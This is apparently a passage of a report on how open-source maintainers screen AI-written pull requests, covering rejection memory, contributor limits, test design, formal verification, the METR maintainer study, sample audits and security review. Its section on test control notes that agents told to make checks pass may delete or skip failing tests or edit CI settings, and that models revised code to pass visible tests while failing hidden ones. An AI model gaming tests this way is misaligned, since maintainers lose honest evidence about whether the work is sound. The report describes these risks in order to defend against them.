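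| Of 1,000 submissions | Passed without memory, sound / unsound | Passed with repeated verdicts, sound / unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sound | 100 / 369 | 90 / 90 |
| 750 sound | 750 / 102 | 675 / 25 |

In the first row, the project loses 10 sound changes and avoids 279 unsound ones, a trade most maintainers would accept. In the second, it loses 75 sound changes and avoids 77 unsound ones. A project that mostly receives good work should therefore be cautious about making rejections permanent, or should let a person review a second rejection.

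Carrying the objection forward is gentler, but a wrong objection can still stay with a good change across resubmissions. A model that sees an old objection may also repeat it too readily, as the models Zheng and colleagues tested sometimes did with faults already fixed. The record is safer if each objection comes with something the program can check again, such as an input that makes the code fail. An objection that nobody could back up this way shouldn't count against the next contributor.

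The project should also keep its own copy of the record. Seven of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected had disappeared from GitHub before they could read them, as had 38 of the 600 that Ehsani and colleagues sampled. According to the newsletter Main Branch, GitHub now lets administrators archive a pull request, which hides it from everyone else. A screening program without administrator permissions then couldn't look up the old rejection, and an honest contributor couldn't see that someone had already tried the same fix.

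### Whether to judge the sender

Apart from the memory of rejections, these controls ignore the code itself. They may block an excellent change from a stranger while letting through a careless one from a collaborator. That seems unfair, and the controls are also poorly targeted if the extra volume comes from regular contributors, as it mostly did in the 294 projects that Afroz and colleagues studied. Newcomers bear most of the burden, as they would with deposits.

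The maintainers answer that they are rationing their own attention, which judging the code uses up. According to GitHub, developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million, while a person still takes about as long to review one. Without rationing, attention still runs out, and a change that nobody reads doesn't get a fair review either. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work. The number of pull requests merged without any review was 31.3% higher in the periods when its customers used AI most than in the periods when they used it least. These are a vendor's figures, and they cover companies rather than volunteer projects.

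This answer justifies some of the controls better than others. A newcomer usually arrives with one patch, so a cap of one or two open pull requests hardly affects that person and mainly restrains people who send many. A short wait after a rejection works the same way. A collaborator-only rule or a vouching requirement, however, blocks even the first patch, and a newcomer who also can't open an issue has few ways to become known. Chiang objects most to the limits on issues for a related reason: people who don't write code use issues to report problems.

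A project can also use the sender's history to order the queue instead of closing it. GitHub (2026) has shown contributors' roles in the list of pull requests since April, so maintainers can start with contributors they know. Strangers then wait longer, and in a project with hundreds of open pull requests, some will never be reviewed. To guarantee newcomers some attention, maintainers could set aside a small, fixed number of reviews each week for first-time contributors' pull requests, picked at random from those that pass CI.

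## Checks that do not depend on the model's opinion

Limits on accounts reduce the number of attempts, but they don't show whether a particular change works. Running the code gives some direct evidence. If a fix for a leap-day bug still crashes on 29 February, running it with that date will reveal the crash, no matter how the contributor describes the change or which account submits it.

### What each check can show

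| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Building the software | The changed code compiles or installs | Whether it does the right thing |
| Existing tests | The cases that the project already tests still work | Every untested case, usually including the reported bug |
| A new test that fails before the change and passes after it | The change alters the tested behaviour | Other inputs, other parts of the program, and whether the test expects the right result |
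| Static analysis (software that examines code without running it) | The code contains none of the patterns that the tool looks for | Any fault outside the tool's rules |
| Reproducing the reported bug | The bug is real in the old version, and the same steps no longer trigger it | Whether the cause has gone or only this symptom |

A new test needs to run on the old code as well as the new. If it passes on both, it is not evidence that the fix works. If it fails on the old code, somebody should check why, because a test that calls a function found only in the new version will fail before the change and pass after it, even if the function does nothing useful. If the pull request is meant to fix a crash on 29 February, for example, the test should fail on the old code because of that crash.

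Static analysis can cover branches that no test reaches, but its rules describe general mistakes, such as using a variable that doesn't exist, so they won't check whether the code handles leap years correctly. Reproducing the bug is most useful before anyone reads the fix, because a bug that nobody can trigger may not exist, or may depend on a setting that the reporter forgot to mention.

Tests miss many bugs. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 2,184 (20%) failed. In one Django task, the official fix converts a database password to text before sending it to another program. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a similar gap in Django, where the tests check the output of a function that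 makes text safe for web pages but not the code that later turns addresses in that text into links.

Running all the developers' tests is an easy way to catch some of the incorrect patches that a smaller selection misses. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's selected tests. When the auditors ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the patches failed. Adding new tests is riskier, because they can require irrelevant details of the official fix. Yu's team found that problem in 53 of the 500 tasks and had to revise the tests.

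Formal verification goes further than testing by proving mathematically that code meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built specifications and proofs for the same 500 tasks and found that about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's patches that passed every hidden test were still flawed. Giving the model a correct specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Most of the specifications that failed covered only part of the required behaviour. For example, a model could prove that the calendar library treats every fourth year as a leap year, and the library would still wrongly accept 29 February 1900.

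### Why the project has to control the tests

In most projects, the tests and the instructions for running them are files in the same repository as the code, so a pull request can change them. A contributor could delete a failing test, mark it as skipped, or edit the CI configuration so that a failure counts as a success. An agent told to make the checks pass may do the same.

The project should run the submitted code against its own copy of the tests and configuration, and run the contributor's new tests separately. A person should review any edit to an existing test, though a deliberate change in behaviour may require one.

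The submitted code can still affect its own test results. Wu and colleagues recount a case in which automated repair tools patched the interpreter for the programming language PHP, and the patched interpreter then helped determine the results of its own tests. It is safer for a separate program to compare the result of each named test with a list of the tests that should have run. Otherwise a run that skips half the tests can look like a success. Results can also be misread by accident. In another audit that Wu and colleagues describe, correcting the software that read the test logs changed the outcome for 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified.

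Running a stranger's code is also dangerous. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes how the hosting company Vercel protects a system of agents that maintains one of its open-source libraries. Each agent works in an isolated environment that holds only the passwords and keys its task requires, and a further layer restricts the agent's network access.

Resubmitting the same code is less likely to get it past a test than past a screening model, because the test usually gives the same result each time. The exception is an intermittent fault. If a timing fault makes a test fail in 80% of runs, five runs give a 67% chance of at least one pass. The project should keep failed runs on record even after a later run passes.

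Contributors can also revise code until it passes the tests they can see. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues report, this raised the number of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches that passed model-written tests from 229 to 251. But the number of these patches that failed hidden tests also rose, from 50 to 64, so patches that failed the hidden tests made up 14 of the 22 extra passes. For GPT-4o, they made up 13 of 22.

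Open-source projects publish their tests, but they can keep some checks private. Symfony's *Experimenting with issue-first open source contributions* describes a new code-editing tool that its maintainer runs on the private applications behind Symfony's websites. The tool's repository doesn't accept pull requests, but a project that does could use the same method. Contributors would find it hard to tailor code to applications they can't see.

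A model can also write missing tests for the project. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how well such tests separate correct patches from incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues report that the best set-up wrote tests that failed on the buggy code and passed on the official fix in 59% of 619 tasks, but the tests also classified every other patch correctly in only 9% of tasks. That is a harsh standard, since each task had 133 patches on average, but the result shows that tests can handle the official fix correctly and still misclassify other patches.

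### Tests compared with maintainers' decisions

Maintainers may not want a change even if it passes every test. The most direct evidence is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models and said whether they would merge each one or ask for changes.

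Nobody told the maintainers which changes came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore expressed the models' acceptance rates as a share of that 68%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the models' changes averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's pass rate. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written pull requests that pass the tests.

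Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI changes that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. Because there were only 47 human changes, the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap is therefore real but its exact size is uncertain, with the adjusted figure falling between about 16 and 30 points across that range.

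Maintainers rejected changes for poor code quality, for breaking other code, and for failing to fix the issue. Better tests might have caught many of the faults in the last two groups, but tests can't do much about poor code quality. Maintainers ignored missing tests, which favored the models, but the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, which put them at a disadvantage. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, now more than a year old, so the proportion may have changed.

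Patches that failed the tests were rarely valid. METR's maintainers reviewed some of them, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample was not random, but the result suggests that failing a good test is a much stronger reason to block a pull request than passing one is to merge it.

### What AutoGPT asks of contributors

AutoGPT's maintainers require contributors to supply some of this evidence. Nicholas Tindle told GitHub that better guidelines had made no difference, because agents didn't look for them. The team moved its instructions into files that coding agents read as they work, and warned there that it would close any pull request that ignored its template. The team wrote software to enforce this but didn't need to run it, because the agents followed the template.

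The template prompts the agent for a test plan, and its wording leads the agent to load instructions for starting the application and trying out the change. Tests must run at least 80% of the lines of backend code. A pull request below this coverage threshold can't be merged, so the agent writes more tests. Agents must also link the commit that fixes a problem before they mark a reviewer's comment as resolved.

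Tindle says AutoGPT now gets almost no pull requests that don't work. Most of the unwanted ones work but don't fit the project's plans, which he considers a much better problem. This is one maintainer's impression, and he gives no figures. Contributors can also meet a coverage requirement with tests that run lines of code without checking the results. And when a contributor reports carrying out a test plan on their own computer, the project has only their word for it until it repeats the tests. AutoGPT can do that with eight agents that run the whole application, but they cost so much that the team uses them only on very small or very large pull requests.

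### Projects that write the code themselves

Some maintainers have stopped taking outside code. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) explains why his team would start automatically closing outside pull requests to tldraw, their drawing tool. Many looked good and passed the tests, and the team had merged a few before he noticed that the contributors ignored the template and had sent dozens of others to other projects. Ruiz uses AI himself and doesn't object to AI-written code. He argues that when code is easy to write, a stranger's code is hardly worth the effort of reviewing.

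Flue, a framework for building agents, has a similar policy. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the project closes every outside pull request, turning those about bugs into issues and those proposing features into discussions. After the maintainers decide what to do, their own agents research, design and write the change, and give it a first review.

With this approach, the project doesn't use the contributor's code, so an outsider can't hide a swapped dependency in a helpful fix. The project also controls how many attempts its agents make. But the agents still start from an outside report, which may be mistaken or malicious, and people can resubmit reports just as they resubmit code.

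A bad report can mislead even a good agent. Ruiz had a script that used Claude to expand his hasty notes into full issues, and some of those issues described bugs that didn't exist. Outside contributors' agents then wrote fixes for these bugs, and tldraw's own agents could have made the same mistake. Ruiz says somebody had to read the issue first and decide whether it made sense.

The maintainers of Astro, a tool for building websites, test each bug report before acting on it. Phillips's *How we built a software factory to drive Astro’s GitHub issue count* describes separate agents that in turn reproduce the bug, find its cause, check whether the behaviour is intentional, and write failing tests and a fix. The team separated these jobs because models tend to force a solution even when there is no bug. The person who reported the bug then tries the fix, and the system opens a pull request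 only if that person confirms that it works.

Astro's open issues fell from over 200 to about 30, but its agents repeatedly edited one condition in a way that fixed the reported bug and broke something else, because no test covered that condition. A reporter who tries the fix on one website could easily miss the damage, and a hostile reporter could deliberately confirm a bad fix.

Vercel's agents also work from outside reports, but a person approves every merge. After four weeks, the agents were writing 25% to 35% of the project's merged pull requests, and open issues had fallen from a peak of 1,022 to 844. These are the company's own figures, and Grammel and Dodds don't say how many of the merged changes later caused trouble.

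Declining outside code may also leave a project with fewer future maintainers. Fred Schott, who created Astro and Flue, acknowledged to Latent Space that a project that relies on fewer and fewer people has a problem when they go on holiday.

### Auditing the screen

A project can measure how well its screen works by having people read a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected pull requests. Most of the extra work comes from the rejected sample, which nobody would otherwise read.

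Suppose a screen has passed 400 of 1,000 submissions and stopped 600. Readers check 100 from each group and find 10 unsound ones among the accepted and 5 sound ones among the rejected. Scaling up gives about 40 unsound submissions passed and 570 stopped, a false acceptance rate of 6.6%. It also gives about 360 sound ones passed and 30 stopped, a false rejection rate of 7.7%. These estimates are rough because finding 5 sound submissions in 100 is compatible with a true share of roughly 2% to 11%, which alone would put the false rejection rate between about 3% and 16%.

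Finding nothing wrong is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a share u of all accepted items is unsound, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest u that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If readers check 100 accepted items and find none unsound, the project can be 95% confident only that the true share of unsound items is below about 3%. To lower that limit to 1%, it needs 300 items with none found unsound, and for 0.1% it needs 3,000. If readers notice only half of the unsound items, each limit doubles.

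This limit applies to the share of accepted work that is unsound, not to the false acceptance rate, which is the share of unsound work that the screen accepts. If only 2% of submissions are unsound and the screen accepts everything, a sample of 100 accepted submissions still has a 13% chance of containing no unsound work.

The sample has to include resubmissions. In the earlier example of independent verdicts, 50% of the changes that pass on the first attempt are sound, but the share over five attempts is only 21%, so an audit of first attempts alone would overstate it. The project should record the attempt number for each item, including attempts from other accounts where it can match them. If later attempts are rare, it should sample them separately and weight the results. It should also sample from all rejections, including those of changes that later passed, or it will miss the false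 rejections that contributors overturned by resubmitting.

Readers shouldn't know the screen's verdict, because it could influence theirs. They will also disagree with each other. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, five developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. Mixing in changes that the project has already merged, as METR did, would show how strict the readers are. Without that comparison, a project might blame the screen for rejections that come from the readers' strictness. The audit needs repeating because error rates change as coding agents improve.

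### Who should merge security-sensitive code

Random audits are a poor way to measure protection against sabotage. If one accepted pull request in 1,000 is hostile, a random sample of 100 will include no hostile ones about 90% of the time. Stricter model reviews stopped some vulnerable changes in experiments by Gong and colleagues, but a clean audit can't show that such reviews would stop a rare attack.

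A maintainer who knows the code should decide whether to merge changes to code that handles logins, encryption, dependencies, releases or CI. A model's objection can hold up a change, but its approval shouldn't count towards the required number of approvals. When the author is a maintainer, a second maintainer should approve the change, because attackers also use trusted accounts.

Vercel's reviewers give documentation fixes a quick glance and new public features a much deeper review. That is sensible, but the minimum level of review should depend on which files a pull request changes, not on a model's label. Otherwise, a pull request described as a documentation fix could also alter a release script and get only a quick glance.

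Documenso's *Why We're Pausing External Pull Requests* (2026) describes a stricter policy. The company, which makes software for signing legal documents, now merges new outside code only from a small group of trusted contributors and asks everyone else for detailed issues. It argues that careful review isn't enough because sophisticated attacks are designed to survive it. That is a fair reason to accept less code from strangers, though trusted contributors' accounts could still be hijacked.
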